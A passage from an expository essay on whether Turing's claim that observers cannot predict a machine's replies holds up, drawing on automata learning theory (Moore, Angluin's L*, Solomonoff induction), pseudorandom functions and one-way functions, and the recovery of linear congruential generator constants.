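| Decimal digit | 10^16 | 634 million years | 1 in 634,000 |
| Teleprinter character | 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^16 years | 1 in 7.7 × 10^13 |

Teleprinter characters fit the hardware best. The pilot machine did its arithmetic in the accumulator, a register of eighty binary digits, twice the length of a line. At five binary digits to a character, the accumulator held exactly sixteen characters, and Turing writes its contents that way in the handbook. A sixteen-digit decimal number needs up to 54 binary digits, so it would also fit in the accumulator but not in one line. However, the hardware gives no particular reason to choose sixteen decimal digits, because a line has room for any twelve-digit number and the accumulator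 for any 24-digit number.

This reading would also help with a puzzle that Copeland and Proudfoot raise. Tunny handles five binary digits at a time, and sixteen is not a multiple of five. They suggest that Turing may have added wheels, or picked sixteen to hide the number of wheels. If the figures are characters, neither suggestion is necessary, because the program would have enciphered sixteen letters in sixteen steps. It would have had to be efficient, though. Sixteen steps of ten wheels make 160 readings, and about 1,100 instructions allow only seven per reading, unless the program took several pins from a wheel at once.

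Other evidence, however, suggests that the sixteen-figure numbers were decimal. Turing was writing for philosophers, who would have taken a sixteen-figure number to be an ordinary decimal one. In the handbook he calls the teleprinter symbols characters, not figures. The pilot machine also had routines for converting numbers between decimal and binary, so a demonstration in decimal would have been easy to arrange.

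With binary figures, the program could have read a number and replied "within two seconds". Sixteen binary digits fit in four teleprinter characters, which take 0.6 seconds to read and another 0.6 to punch, leaving 0.8 seconds for the calculation, or about 440 instructions. Sixteen characters would take more than two seconds just to read. But the table shows how quickly an observer could list every reply of a memoryless program with binary figures, and Turing would surely have noticed this. Decimal figures therefore remain the most likely, with teleprinter characters a reasonable alternative.

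### Wheels that move and values not yet tried

The wheels in Copeland and Proudfoot's machine move, so even a number already tried would usually get a different reply. This fits badly with Turing's words "untried values".

The obvious fix is to return the wheels to the same starting position before each new number. The program would then be memoryless but trivial to predict, because it would add the same key every time. In the earlier example, an observer who sees I become L can add the two codes, get 00100, and work out the reply to every other letter. One question would also be enough for sixteen-figure inputs.

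Another possible design uses the number to set the starting positions of the wheels, and replies with the key they then produce. The same number would always get the same reply, and one reply would not immediately reveal the others. The ten wheels have about 7.1 × 10^15 starting positions, which is also a sixteen-figure number, but this is probably a coincidence. There is no record of Turing writing such a program. The program would not encipher messages by itself, but two people who both had it could add its replies to their messages as a key.

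Turing may have written "untried" without thinking about repeated questions, so the word does not rule out wheels that keep moving. But anyone recreating his program as a wheel cipher to test the challenge has to choose between these designs. The choice greatly affects the result, because one of them fails after a single question.

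## What theorems say an observer can learn

Nobody can test Turing's lost program, but mathematicians have proved theorems about what an observer can learn about any machine without looking inside it. Edward Moore, an American mathematician, proved some of the earliest in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His sequential machines are Turing's discrete-state machines. An experimenter gives a machine a series of inputs and notes the outputs, and may choose each input after seeing the outputs so far.

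### Moore's theorems

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on how many states it may have. Suppose an observer works the lever of Turing's wheel for a million seconds, and the lamp always does what the transition table predicts. A machine with the same wheel and a counter that turns the lamp off for good after two million seconds would produce the same record. However long the experiment, someone could build a machine with enough extra states to match the predictions throughout and behave differently afterwards.

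This theorem is about certainty, so it does little to support Turing's claim. Any law of nature that has held so far might fail tomorrow, and the opponent Turing had in mind would hardly ask for more certainty about a computer than scientists have about gravity.

If the observer knows a limit on the number of states, it becomes possible to identify the machine, because there are only finitely many tables to consider. A machine with three states, two inputs and one lamp has six entries for the next state, each with three possible values, and three entries for the lamp, each with two. That makes 3^6 × 2^3, or 5,832 tables. The observer can try inputs on which two of the remaining tables disagree and cross out the tables that were wrong. Moore showed that this ends with a single table, apart from others that always give the same outputs as it does, provided the machine can get from any state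 to any other. Without that condition, an early input might send the machine into a few states it can never leave, and the observer would learn nothing about the others.

### The combination lock

Identification can still take a very long time. Moore's example is a machine that works like a combination lock. Its inputs are 0 and 1. Each correct digit moves the machine one state forward, a wrong digit sends it back to the start, and its lamp lights only in the last state.

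A lock with a combination of 34 binary digits needs only 35 states. The lamp can light only if the last 34 inputs were the combination, so each new input tests at most one possibility. At Turing's two seconds per input, testing all 2^34 possibilities, about 17 billion, would take about 1,090 years, and every further digit would double the time. Yet the combination needs only 34 binary digits of storage and a record of the machine's progress through it needs six, so both would fit in one forty-digit line of the Manchester computer.

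The lock is still very easy to predict. An observer who always says that the lamp will stay dark will be right until the combination comes up, which may never happen. The lock has the same weakness as a program with one secret exception. It therefore better supports Turing's 1949 remark about finding a program than his 1950 claim about predicting replies.

### Learning the wheel by asking questions

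Moore's observer works through a list of possible machines. In 1987 the American computer scientist Dana Angluin published a much faster method, called L*, in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*. The learner in L* can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner chooses a series of inputs and asks for the machine's output at the end of it, always from the same starting state. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete conjecture about the machine, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a series of inputs on which the conjecture is wrong.

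The method works as follows on Turing's wheel, starting at q1. In each second the lever either leaves the wheel free or holds it.

1. The learner asks whether the lamp is on at the start, after one free second, and after one held second. It is off each time.
2. The simplest machine that fits these answers has one state and a lamp that never lights. The learner puts this forward as a conjecture.
3. The teacher rejects it and gives a counterexample: after two free seconds, the lamp is on.
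4. The learner adds that series to a table of observations, together with its shorter beginnings, and asks what one more second of each kind would do.
5. The answers reveal an inconsistency. The lamp is off both at the start and after one free second, so the learner had treated these as the same state. But one more free second leaves the lamp off in the first case and lights it in the second. They must be different states, so the learner adds a column to the table that tells them apart.

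The completed table has these entries.

| What the lever has done | Lamp now | Lamp after one more free second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | off | off |
| Free | off | on |
| Free, free | on | off |
| Held | off | off |
| Free, held | off | on |
| Free, free, free | off | off |
| Free, free, held | on | off |

The first three rows all differ, so they stand for three states. The other four show where the lever leads from each state. The row for "held", for example, matches the row for "nothing yet", so holding the wheel at the start leaves it where it was. The row for three free seconds also matches "nothing yet", so the wheel is back where it started. So the learner's second conjecture is Turing's transition table, and the teacher confirms it. The learner has asked about eleven series of inputs and made two conjectures.

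L* is efficient for larger machines too. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, proves that a version of L* never needs more conjectures than the machine has states. Filling in the table for a machine with m states and k inputs takes at most m²(1 + k) questions, and analysing each counterexample takes a few more. Learning a machine with a thousand states and two inputs would take about three million questions, or ten weeks at two seconds each.

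Computer scientists call a method like this polynomial, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. But here the size is the number of states. If a program can change a thousand binary digits of its store, it may have 2^1,000 states, which is too many to ask even one question about each. A memoryless program can pose the same difficulty. Suppose it gives a different reply to every sixteen-digit decimal number. If it reads the number one digit at a time, it must be in one of 10^16 states by the time it has read the last digit. If it takes in the whole number at once, it can have a single state, but it has 10^16 possible inputs. Either way, filling in the table takes hundreds of millions of years.

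However, a huge number of states does not always make a machine hard to learn. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Rivest and Schapire count different tests instead of states. They treat two tests as equivalent if both give the same result as each other from every starting state. They call the number of different tests the machine's diversity, which can be as small as the logarithm of the number of states. One example is a ring of a thousand binary digits, of which the observer sees only one. One input turns the ring by a place and another flips the visible digit. The ring has 2^1,000 states, but every test amounts to reading one of the thousand digits, either as it stands or flipped, so there are only 2,000 different tests. An observer could learn such a machine quickly, so Turing's program needed complicated behaviour as well as a large store to be hard to learn.

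### Doing without the teacher

Turing's observer has no teacher to supply counterexamples. Turing could have supplied them, since he had the program, but they would have given the observer information that was supposed to come from the replies.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows how much counterexamples matter. She considers machines that, much like Moore's lock, accept exactly one series of n binary digits. If the teacher answers wrong conjectures only with "no", each answer rules out one possibility, and the learner may need 2^n − 1 questions. But a teacher who must also give a counterexample has to reveal the series as soon as the learner conjectures that the machine accepts nothing.

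Angluin also describes replacing the teacher with tests of each conjecture on random inputs. If a conjecture is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 460 random tests is less than 0.99^460, or about 1%. An observer who makes several conjectures needs somewhat more tests for each. A conjecture that passes may still be wrong about rare inputs, such as a lock's combination, but it will usually predict correctly.

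An observer can learn some machines exactly without a teacher. The method in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* starts with a random series of inputs long enough to take the machine through all its states, and uses that series to decide what to try next. This method suits the wheel, which will visit all three positions in four seconds on average if a coin toss decides each second whether the lever holds it. On the 34-digit lock, random inputs would typically take centuries to reach the last state.

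L* also assumes that the learner can return the machine to its starting state before every question. Turing doesn't say whether his observer could restart the program. This makes no difference if the program is memoryless, but it would if the program simulated cipher wheels that kept moving. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, showed how to manage without a restart. A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has ended up in. Two free seconds are enough for the wheel:

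- If the lamp goes off and then on, the wheel is now at q3.
- If it goes on and then off, the wheel is at q1.
- If it stays off for both seconds, the wheel is at q2.

The observer can then continue from a known state. At first the observer doesn't know a homing sequence, because finding one seems to require the table. Rivest and Schapire's method starts with a guess at the sequence and improves it whenever two runs that should have ended in the same state then behave differently. The method still requires a teacher to correct its conjectures.

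Someone who can only watch a machine has a harder task, but can sometimes still learn to predict it. In *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) studied machines whose connections between states can be arbitrary but whose outputs are assigned to the states at random. An observer who watches such a machine respond to random inputs, with no restart, can learn to predict it after a number of mistakes that is polynomial in the number of states. So a small machine that nobody designed to be difficult can often be learned from observation alone.

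### The smallest machine that fits the record

An observer might instead collect a long record of inputs and outputs and look for the smallest machine that agrees with it. Anybody can write down a machine that just repeats the record, but it would be useless for predicting later outputs. A small machine that agrees with a long record has probably captured some regularity in it.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method can solve all such problems, an assumption written P ≠ NP. On the same assumption, Pitt and Warmuth proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that no polynomial method can guarantee a machine whose number of states is below the square, the cube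 or any other fixed power of the smallest possible number.

Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, strengthened this result almost as far as possible. They showed that it is hard to find a machine whose size is within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the size of the record and ε is any small positive number. A machine that merely repeats the record has about n states, so it is at most about n times the size of the smallest. In the worst case, an efficient method can therefore guarantee hardly any improvement on copying the record.

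These theorems give Turing's claim only limited support. They concern the worst possible records, and a particular program may produce records that are much easier to learn from. They also concern finding a small transition table, whereas Turing asked only for correct predictions, which an observer might get from a formula or another kind of program. Ruling out every efficient method of prediction requires stronger assumptions, and the known proofs use assumptions from cryptography.

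### How many replies are enough

The replies may still contain enough information. If the program is memoryless and occupies 40,000 binary digits, which is Copeland and Proudfoot's larger estimate of its size, then it is one of the 2^40,000 ways of filling that much store. An observer who knew the computer's instruction code and had unlimited computation could consider them all.

Before each reply, this observer runs every candidate program on the new number and predicts the most common reply. After the machine replies, the observer discards every candidate that gave a different answer. Each wrong prediction cuts the list at least in half, because the candidates with the right answer cannot outnumber those with the most common answer. Turing's program always stays on the list, and after 40,000 halvings it would be the only one left. The observer can therefore make at most 40,000 mistakes,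 however long the questioning goes on and whoever chooses the numbers. Angluin describes this majority-vote strategy for yes-or-no questions, as a special case of a result Barzdin and Freivald published in 1972.

If the program were so opaque that the observer got every prediction wrong from the start, the mistakes would end after 40,000 questions, or about 22 hours. But a program with a secret exception may cause a mistake centuries later, and the observer cannot know that it was the last.

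If the inputs are random, the observer can also work out how many replies are enough for reliable prediction, for example to predict 99 replies in every hundred correctly, with a one per cent risk of failing because the sample was unlucky.

1. Call a candidate bad if it gives the wrong reply to more than one per cent of inputs.
2. A bad candidate has a chance of less than 0.99 of agreeing with the machine on one random input, and less than 0.99^m of agreeing on m of them.
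3. There are at most 2^40,000 bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is less than 2^40,000 × 0.99^m.
4. Since 0.99^m is less than e^(−m/100), that chance is below one per cent if m is at least 100 × (40,000 × ln 2 + ln 100).

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693 and that of 100 is about 4.6, so m is about 2.8 million replies. At two seconds each, the observer would collect them in 64 days. Any candidate that agreed with all of them would suffice, whether or not it was the program Turing wrote. If the program had only 1,000 binary digits, the same calculation gives about 70,000 replies, which would take 39 hours.

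Both figures are upper limits, so fewer replies might be enough. If the candidates' answers were as scattered as random sixteen-digit numbers, each reply would rule out all but about one in 10^16 of the wrong candidates. About 750 replies, collected in 25 minutes, would then leave very few candidates.

The majority vote still makes at most 40,000 mistakes when the program has a memory, provided the 40,000 digits include everything the program stores at the start, because each candidate then has a definite answer to every question in the sequence. The 64-day figure, however, depends on the program being memoryless, because step 2 assumes that a candidate's chance of being wrong is the same for every question.

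### Why nobody could do the calculation

Running one candidate is easy, because the observer can cross off any that would have taken the Manchester computer more than two seconds. But the list is too long to check, with 2^40,000 programs, or about 1 followed by 12,041 zeros. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10^80) had checked 10^20 programs a second for 10^18 seconds, which is more than twice the age of the universe, together they would have checked 10^118 programs. Even the smaller estimate of the program's size gives about 10^301 candidates.

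Angluin likewise says that keeping an explicit list is infeasible for most kinds of rule, but she gives a case in which the learner can take the majority vote without one. Suppose a machine answers yes or no to a sixteen-digit binary number. It answers yes only if the number meets certain conditions, each of which mentions at most two digits, such as "the third digit is 1 or the seventh is 0". There are at most 33², or 1,089, such conditions, so there are at most 2^1,089 sets of them.

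The learner starts by assuming that every possible condition applies, and predicts yes only for a number that meets every remaining condition. Whenever the machine replies yes to a number for which the learner predicted no, the learner deletes the conditions that the number breaks. This method gives exactly the same predictions as a majority vote over all the remaining sets of conditions. The learner makes at most 1,089 mistakes, because each one removes at least one condition. A person could carry out the method with pencil and paper.

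So the size of the list alone does not prove Turing right. His observer would fail if every method took an impossible amount of work, but might succeed if the program's structure allowed a quicker method.

### Programs of any length

The majority vote works only if the observer knows a limit on the program's size. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff removed this condition in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). In his method, now called Solomonoff induction, the observer considers programs of every length and gives a program of L binary digits a weight of 2^−L, so each additional digit halves the weight. If no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to no more than one. The observer discards programs that disagree with the record. The probability of a possible next reply is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that give that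 reply.

If the observer always predicts the reply with the most weight, the earlier argument about mistakes still applies. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining weight. The total starts at one or less and cannot fall below the weight of the true program, 2^−L, so there can be at most L mistakes. The observer does not need to know L in advance. L depends on the language the programs are written in. If that language were not the Manchester computer's own, the observer would have to add the length of a description of how that computer works.

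Solomonoff's method also shows how little Moore's first theorem limits prediction. An observer who does not know how many states a machine has can never be certain of having identified it, but will make only a limited number of mistakes in predicting it. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, however, because some programs run for ever without replying, and Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general procedure can determine which ones. This problem does not arise for the Manchester program, which had to reply within two seconds.

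Turing's claim is false for a reasoner with unlimited computation, unless a single unforeseen reply counts as a failure to predict the machine. Such a reasoner could predict nearly all the replies after 64 days of random questions, even if the program is as large as the higher estimate. Turing can therefore be right about people only if they could not carry out the calculation in a thousand years.

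## What cryptographic theory says

If nobody could predict Turing's program, it was because finding a program that fits its replies takes too much work. Cryptographers study this kind of difficulty because a cipher is useless if outsiders can work out its secret settings in a reasonable time. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali opened *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986) with Turing's challenge. They defined exactly what a machine must do to meet it, and showed how to build one if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

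### An exam for the observer

Their machine is memoryless and answers one number of k binary digits with another. It uses a public method and a secret key, a number of k digits picked at random. The observer knows the method but not the key, and can calculate only for a time that is polynomial in k. The observer then takes an exam:

1. The observer asks for the replies to any inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies.
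2. The observer names an input that is still untried.
3. The examiner shows the observer two numbers in random order. One is the machine's reply to that input and the other is random.
4. The observer, who can ask nothing more, says which is the reply.

A blind guess is right half the time. The observer's advantage is the amount by which the chance of being right exceeds a half. Suppose an observer can predict only the last digit of a decimal reply. The random number ends in the same digit one time in ten, in which case the observer has to guess. The observer is therefore right 95% of the time, an advantage of 0.45.

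The machine meets the challenge if every such observer's advantage is negligible, meaning smaller than one divided by any fixed power of k once k is large enough. An advantage of 2^−k is negligible, and is below 1/k^10, for instance, whenever k is at least 59. An advantage of 1/k^10 is not negligible, although it is only 10^−20 when k is 100. Negligible is defined this way because an observer with advantage d needs roughly 1/d² exams to show that its success isn't luck. If d is 1/k^10, that is k^20 exams, which is still polynomial in k.

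Goldreich and colleagues proved that a machine meets this standard exactly when no efficient observer can tell its replies from completely random ones. Cryptographers now call such a machine a pseudorandom function.

The exam settles several points that Turing left vague, all in the observer's favour. The observer chooses the questions and the test, and only has to recognise the reply. The program with one secret exception fails at once, because the observer would recognise the number it returns unchanged.

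The key must be secret because anyone who had it could run the method and compute every reply. The method can be public because all the observer's uncertainty comes from the random choice of key. This helps cryptographers, since a stolen key is easier to replace than a whole design. In Turing's challenge the entire program is secret, but one can treat its digits as the key and the Manchester computer's instruction code as the public method. However, Turing wrote his digits for a purpose rather than picking them at random.

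Goldreich and colleagues also compare the exam with physics. Provided one-way functions exist, their observer fails even when the underlying laws are simple, it can choose its experiments, and approximate laws are good enough. These are the conditions under which predicting nature may look feasible. The result is a much stronger reply to Turing's opponent than an undocumented program, because the observer has nearly everything the opponent could ask for except a look inside the machine.

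### The tree construction

A machine with completely random replies is easy to describe. It looks up each reply in a table filled with random numbers. But the table needs k binary digits for each of 2^k inputs, which comes to nearly 10^18 binary digits for numbers of sixteen decimal digits, or 54 binary ones. Goldreich and colleagues replaced the table with a key of k binary digits and a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random number, the seed, into a longer number that no efficient observer can distinguish from a random one. Their generator doubles the length of the seed.

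The method is easiest to follow with three-digit numbers. This made-up generator turns each seed into six digits, shown here as two halves.

| Seed | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 011 |
| 001 | 110 | 100 |
| 010 | 001 | 111 |
| 011 | 100 | 010 |
| 100 | 111 | 001 |
| 101 | 010 | 110 |
| 110 | 011 | 000 |
| 111 | 000 | 101 |

The machine reads the input one digit at a time. For a 0 it keeps the first half of the generator's output, for a 1 it keeps the second half, and the half it keeps becomes the next seed. If the key is 110 and the input is 011:

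1. The machine starts with the key, 110. The first digit is 0, so it keeps the first half, 011.
2. The next digit is 1, so it looks up 011 and keeps the second half, 010.
3. The last digit is 1, so it looks up 010 and keeps the second half, 111. This is the reply.

The possible calculations form a tree with the key at the root, two branches below each number, and the eight replies at the ends. With this key, the replies to 000 through 111, in order, are 111, 001, 001, 111, 010, 110, 100 and 010. Two inputs can get the same reply, which would be a fault in a cipher, but Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff later used pseudorandom functions to build versions that give every input a different reply.

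The toy machine is not secure, since an observer could try all eight keys after one question. With a long key and a good generator, however, predicting the tree's replies is as hard as telling the generator's output from random numbers. The proof replaces the two numbers just below the root with truly random ones, then the four below those, and so on down the tree. After k replacements every reply is random. If an observer can tell the original machine from the random one, at least one of these steps must affect the observer's verdict, and that observer could be used to tell the generator's output from random numbers.

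The loss in this argument is modest. If an observer says "random" one per cent more often for one machine than for the other, and the tree has 54 levels, then each step makes an average difference of at least one part in 5,400. The full tree would be far too big to fill in, but the proof involves only the branches that the observer's questions reach.

### One-way functions, generators and pseudorandom functions

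A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large random primes is a likely example. A computer can do it in an instant, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product.

A one-way function may still be easy to predict in the exam. With the RSA cipher, for instance, anyone who has seen two numbers deciphered can multiply the results to decipher the product of those numbers. The tree construction hides such patterns.

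If a one-way function never gives the same output for two different inputs, one can build a generator by applying it repeatedly and collecting a hard-to-predict digit each time. Other one-way functions need more elaborate methods, and *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) gives one that works for all of them. The tree then turns the generator into a pseudorandom function.

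One-way functions, pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions either all exist or all fail to exist, because each implication also holds in reverse. A pseudorandom function gives a generator, since its replies to 0, 1, 2 and so on turn a short key into a long number. A generator that doubles the length of a k-bit seed is itself a one-way function. Anyone who could recover seeds from its outputs could tell those outputs from random numbers, because only about one in 2^k numbers of that length has a seed.

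### Simple machines that are hard to learn

The tree shows that some efficient programs are unpredictable if one-way functions exist, but not how simple such programs can be. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, found much simpler examples by treating an eavesdropper as a learner.

In a small version of RSA, the public information is the number 33 and the exponent 3. To encipher 8, the sender cubes it and takes the remainder on division by 33, which is 17. The receiver, who knows that 33 is 3 × 11, can work out a private exponent, 7. Raising 17 to the seventh power and taking the remainder on division by 33 gives back 8. In a full-sized version, an eavesdropper cannot decipher a message, but she can produce examples of correct deciphering by enciphering messages of her own. If she could learn from these examples to decipher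 new messages, she would have broken the cipher.

Kearns and Valiant ask the learner to predict only the last binary digit of the deciphered message. Doing this even slightly better than chance would be enough to break RSA. They also include the remainders of some powers of the enciphered number in each example. Here these are 17, 25 and 31, the remainders when 17, 17² and 17⁴ are divided by 33. Anyone can calculate these, so they don't weaken the cipher, but they make deciphering very simple for someone with the key. The key here is 7, which is 1 + 2 + 4, so the receiver multiplies 17 × 25 × 31 and takes the remainder, which is 8. A fairly small Boolean formula, built from "and", "or" and "not", can do this even for large numbers.

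They concluded that no efficient method can learn to predict all such formulae from random examples, provided at least one of three problems is hard:

- deciphering RSA without the key;
- deciding whether a number is the remainder of a square on division by a product of two unknown primes;
- factoring the product of two primes that both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

A reduction by Pitt and Warmuth extends this result to finite automata, which are machines like Turing's wheel that answer yes or no after reading a series of digits. Earlier theorems had ruled out only efficient ways of finding a small transition table, while this one rules out efficient prediction in any form. It applies to examples from a distribution designed to be difficult, so it is compatible with the finding that observers can learn typical automata from random inputs.

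The hardness result for learning automata is also compatible with L*, an algorithm that learns automata efficiently by choosing their inputs. The reduction repeats the same digits many times in the input, so that an automaton can evaluate the formula without remembering them all. An automaton of reasonable size cannot check that the copies match. An observer who chooses the inputs can therefore give it copies that differ and learn how it works.

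Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) describes machines that an observer can't learn to predict any better by choosing their inputs. One example is a set of automata that accepts an input only if every member accepts it. Some members can check that the copies in the input match, so the set rejects any input whose copies differ. If any of the same three problems is hard, no efficient method can learn to predict such sets, or Boolean formulae, even when the observer chooses the inputs. The proof uses a kind of encryption that stays secure when an attacker can have other messages deciphered.

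They also give a result about formulae made up of conditions that must all hold. Suppose a machine replies "no" unless its input carries a valid digital signature. An observer who can't forge signatures can get informative replies only for inputs that are already signed. Now suppose there are one-way functions that even specially built circuits of polynomial size can't invert. It follows that either an observer can predict these formulae without choosing inputs, at least when the examples come from a source of limited complexity, or choosing inputs doesn't make them predictable.

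### If there are no one-way functions

If cryptography is impossible, efficient prediction is possible on average. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) showed this in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, using a version of Solomonoff induction that limits how long programs can run. They called it universal extrapolation and wrote that it is possible "precisely when cryptography is not".

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines extrapolation for a setting in which someone picks random digits, runs a known procedure on them and publishes the result. An extrapolator in effect inverts the procedure. It takes the result and proposes digits that could have produced it, choosing among the possibilities with nearly the right probabilities.

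In Turing's challenge, the random digits would be a program of 1,000 digits and a list of questions, and the result would be the questions with their replies. The extrapolator outputs a program that fits those replies, and the observer runs it on a new question. Any program that fits about 70,000 random replies should predict well, and finding one would be feasible if one-way functions did not exist.

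Extrapolation that works on average may still fail for a small share of programs, and a program written to baffle observers could be among them. Impagliazzo and Levin also point out that functions might be hard to invert for some input lengths and easy for others, so prediction might be possible only at certain lengths.

They left the details of the proofs to a later paper. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) develops a general framework for building strong learning methods that work if no one-way function exists. Pessiland is the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which many problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. It has neither secure ciphers nor quick solutions to those problems, but people there could predict how machines will behave.

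Liu and Pass linked prediction to compression in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given time. A thousand sixteen-digit decimal replies take about 53,000 binary digits to write out, but if they are Turing's program's replies to the numbers 0 to 999, that program and a short loop could print them. Almost certainly, no short program could print a thousand random replies, so someone who could always measure this complexity could tell the program's replies from random ones.

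Compressible strings are rare, so a method that is wrong for only a few strings might still be wrong about the replies. Liu and Pass overcame this difficulty and proved that one-way functions exist exactly when no efficient method can find the complexity, under a suitable polynomial time limit, of nearly all randomly chosen strings. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) lists many later results of this kind. In one, the hard task is approximating the time-limited version of Solomonoff's probabilities.

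Two papers from 2026 examine how far learning depends on the absence of one-way functions. *Learning with Simulators* uses a method that samples from the time-limited universal distribution instead of calculating its probabilities. The method cannot make pseudorandom functions predictable, if they exist, but it may help with other sources. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* calls the assumption that one-way functions do not exist seemingly implausible. Extrapolating every source efficiently requires that assumption. The paper leaves open whether extrapolation can give unconditional results for classes of sources that exclude cryptographically hard ones.

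### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, P is not equal to NP. Checking a proposed input is easy, since one can compute the function and compare the outputs, so if P were equal to NP, finding such an input would be easy too. A proof that pseudorandom functions exist would therefore settle one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. According to Håstad and colleagues, nobody knows whether one-way functions must exist if P is not equal to NP. Nanashima's *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* describes two ways they might not. The hard cases of NP problems might be too rare to use, or they might be common without giving any secure cryptography.

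Maurer (2016) explains in *Cryptography and Computation after Turing* that nobody has proved useful lower limits on the work such problems require from a general computer. The strong limits proved so far apply only to restricted methods, such as those that can't exploit the way numbers are written. Pseudorandom functions are also an obstacle to finding better proofs, as Bogdanov and Rosen mention in *Pseudorandom Functions*. Many ways of proving that a function is hard to compute would also provide an efficient test for telling random functions from easily computed ones, and no such test exists if pseudorandom functions exist.

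The evidence for one-way functions is that people have tried for decades to invert the likely candidates and failed. This is good evidence, but it is slightly awkward for Turing's argument, because he warns against concluding that something does not exist because people have not found it.

Even a proof would not settle whether Turing's own program was unpredictable. The theorems describe how families of machines with random keys behave as the keys get longer. Any single program is perfectly predictable to an observer who happens to have a copy. The theorems might also hold only for keys much longer than anything the Manchester computer could store.

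The computer could have run a small tree. If the tree had 54 levels and two seconds to run, each level would have had about 37 milliseconds, enough for one multiplication and eight ordinary instructions. But so little calculation probably could not make a secure generator.

### Changing one digit of the input

One necessary property, diffusion, is easier to check in a particular program. The American mathematician Claude Shannon recommended it in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), using the term for spreading the regularities of a message over a long stretch of the enciphered text. Designers now use it to mean making every digit of the input affect every digit of the reply. Changing one input digit should then change about half the digits of a binary reply, or nine-tenths of the digits of a decimal one.

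Adding a fixed key provides no diffusion, since changing one binary digit of the input changes only the same digit of the reply. Multiplication can provide some, depending on which digits the program keeps. Suppose it multiplies a four-digit number by 7,389. The products for 1234 and 2234 are 9,118,026 and 16,507,026. If the program keeps the last four digits, the replies are 8026 and 7026, which differ only in the first digit. An observer could soon predict the last digit of every reply, because it depends only on the last digit of the input. If the program keeps the middle four digits of the eight-digit product, the replies are 1180 and 5070, which differ in three places. Repeating the multiplication would spread the change further.

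A program needs diffusion to pass the exam, but even excellent diffusion doesn't guarantee a pass. Suppose each digit of a 54-digit binary reply is the sum, without carrying, of about half the input digits. Changing any input digit then changes about half the digits of the reply. Yet an observer who asks about zero and the 54 inputs that contain a single 1 can work out every other reply by addition. Collecting these 55 replies takes less than two minutes at two seconds each.

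Shannon combined diffusion with confusion, meaning a relation between the key and the enciphered text that is too complicated to work out. A few dozen rounds of multiplying and discarding digits would provide some of both. No theorem establishes how many rounds are enough, so designers have to rely on other people's attempts to predict the replies.

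## Attempts to predict machines from their output

There is no record of anyone trying to predict Turing's own program, but people have tried to predict many others. Mathematicians have recovered the secret constants of random-number generators from a few outputs, cryptographers have attacked ciphers for decades, and researchers have recently trained neural networks to predict the generators' output. Their success depended much more on the kind of program than on its length.

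### A rule that two questions reveal

A short program can be easy to predict. Suppose a memoryless program multiplies the number it receives by a secret constant a, adds another secret constant c, and keeps the last sixteen digits. The constants need at most 54 binary digits each, so the program would fit easily into Turing's 1,000 units of storage. Its reply to 0 is c and its reply to 1 is a + c, so subtracting the first reply from the second gives a. After these two replies, which take four seconds, the observer can calculate every other reply.

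In a four-digit version with a = 7,389 and c = 2,046, the machine answers 0 with 2046 and 1 with 9435. The difference between the replies, 7389, is a. To predict the reply to 1234, the observer calculates 7,389 × 1,234 + 2,046 = 9,120,072 and keeps the last four digits, 0072.

An observer who can't choose the inputs is only slightly worse off. Any two inputs suffice if their difference is odd and doesn't end in 5. Two random inputs meet this condition four times in ten, so a few replies are nearly always enough.

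The program could instead divide the total by a secret number m, the modulus, and reply with the remainder. These replies are not much harder to predict. With a = 13, c = 7 and m = 101, the replies to the numbers from 0 to 8 are 7, 20, 33, 46, 59, 72, 85, 98 and 10. Each is 13 more than the one before until the last, which is 88 less because the total has passed the modulus. Adding 13 and 88 gives the modulus, 101.

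A linear congruential generator uses the same rule but feeds each result back in as the next input. Programmers have often used such generators to supply random-looking numbers because they are fast. The observer can now only watch, but five outputs may still be enough. With the same constants and a starting value of 5, the generator produces 5, 72, 34, 45 and 87. *Recover Linear Congruential Generator (LCG) Parameters*, a set of online notes, gives this method:

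1. Subtract each number from the next, which gives 67, −38, 11 and 42. This removes c, so each difference is a times the one before, apart from a multiple of m.
2. In any three neighbouring differences, the product of the outer two therefore equals the square of the middle one, again apart from a multiple of m. Here 67 × 11 − 38² is −707, and −38 × 42 − 11² is −1,717.
3. Both results must be multiples of m. Their greatest common divisor is 101.
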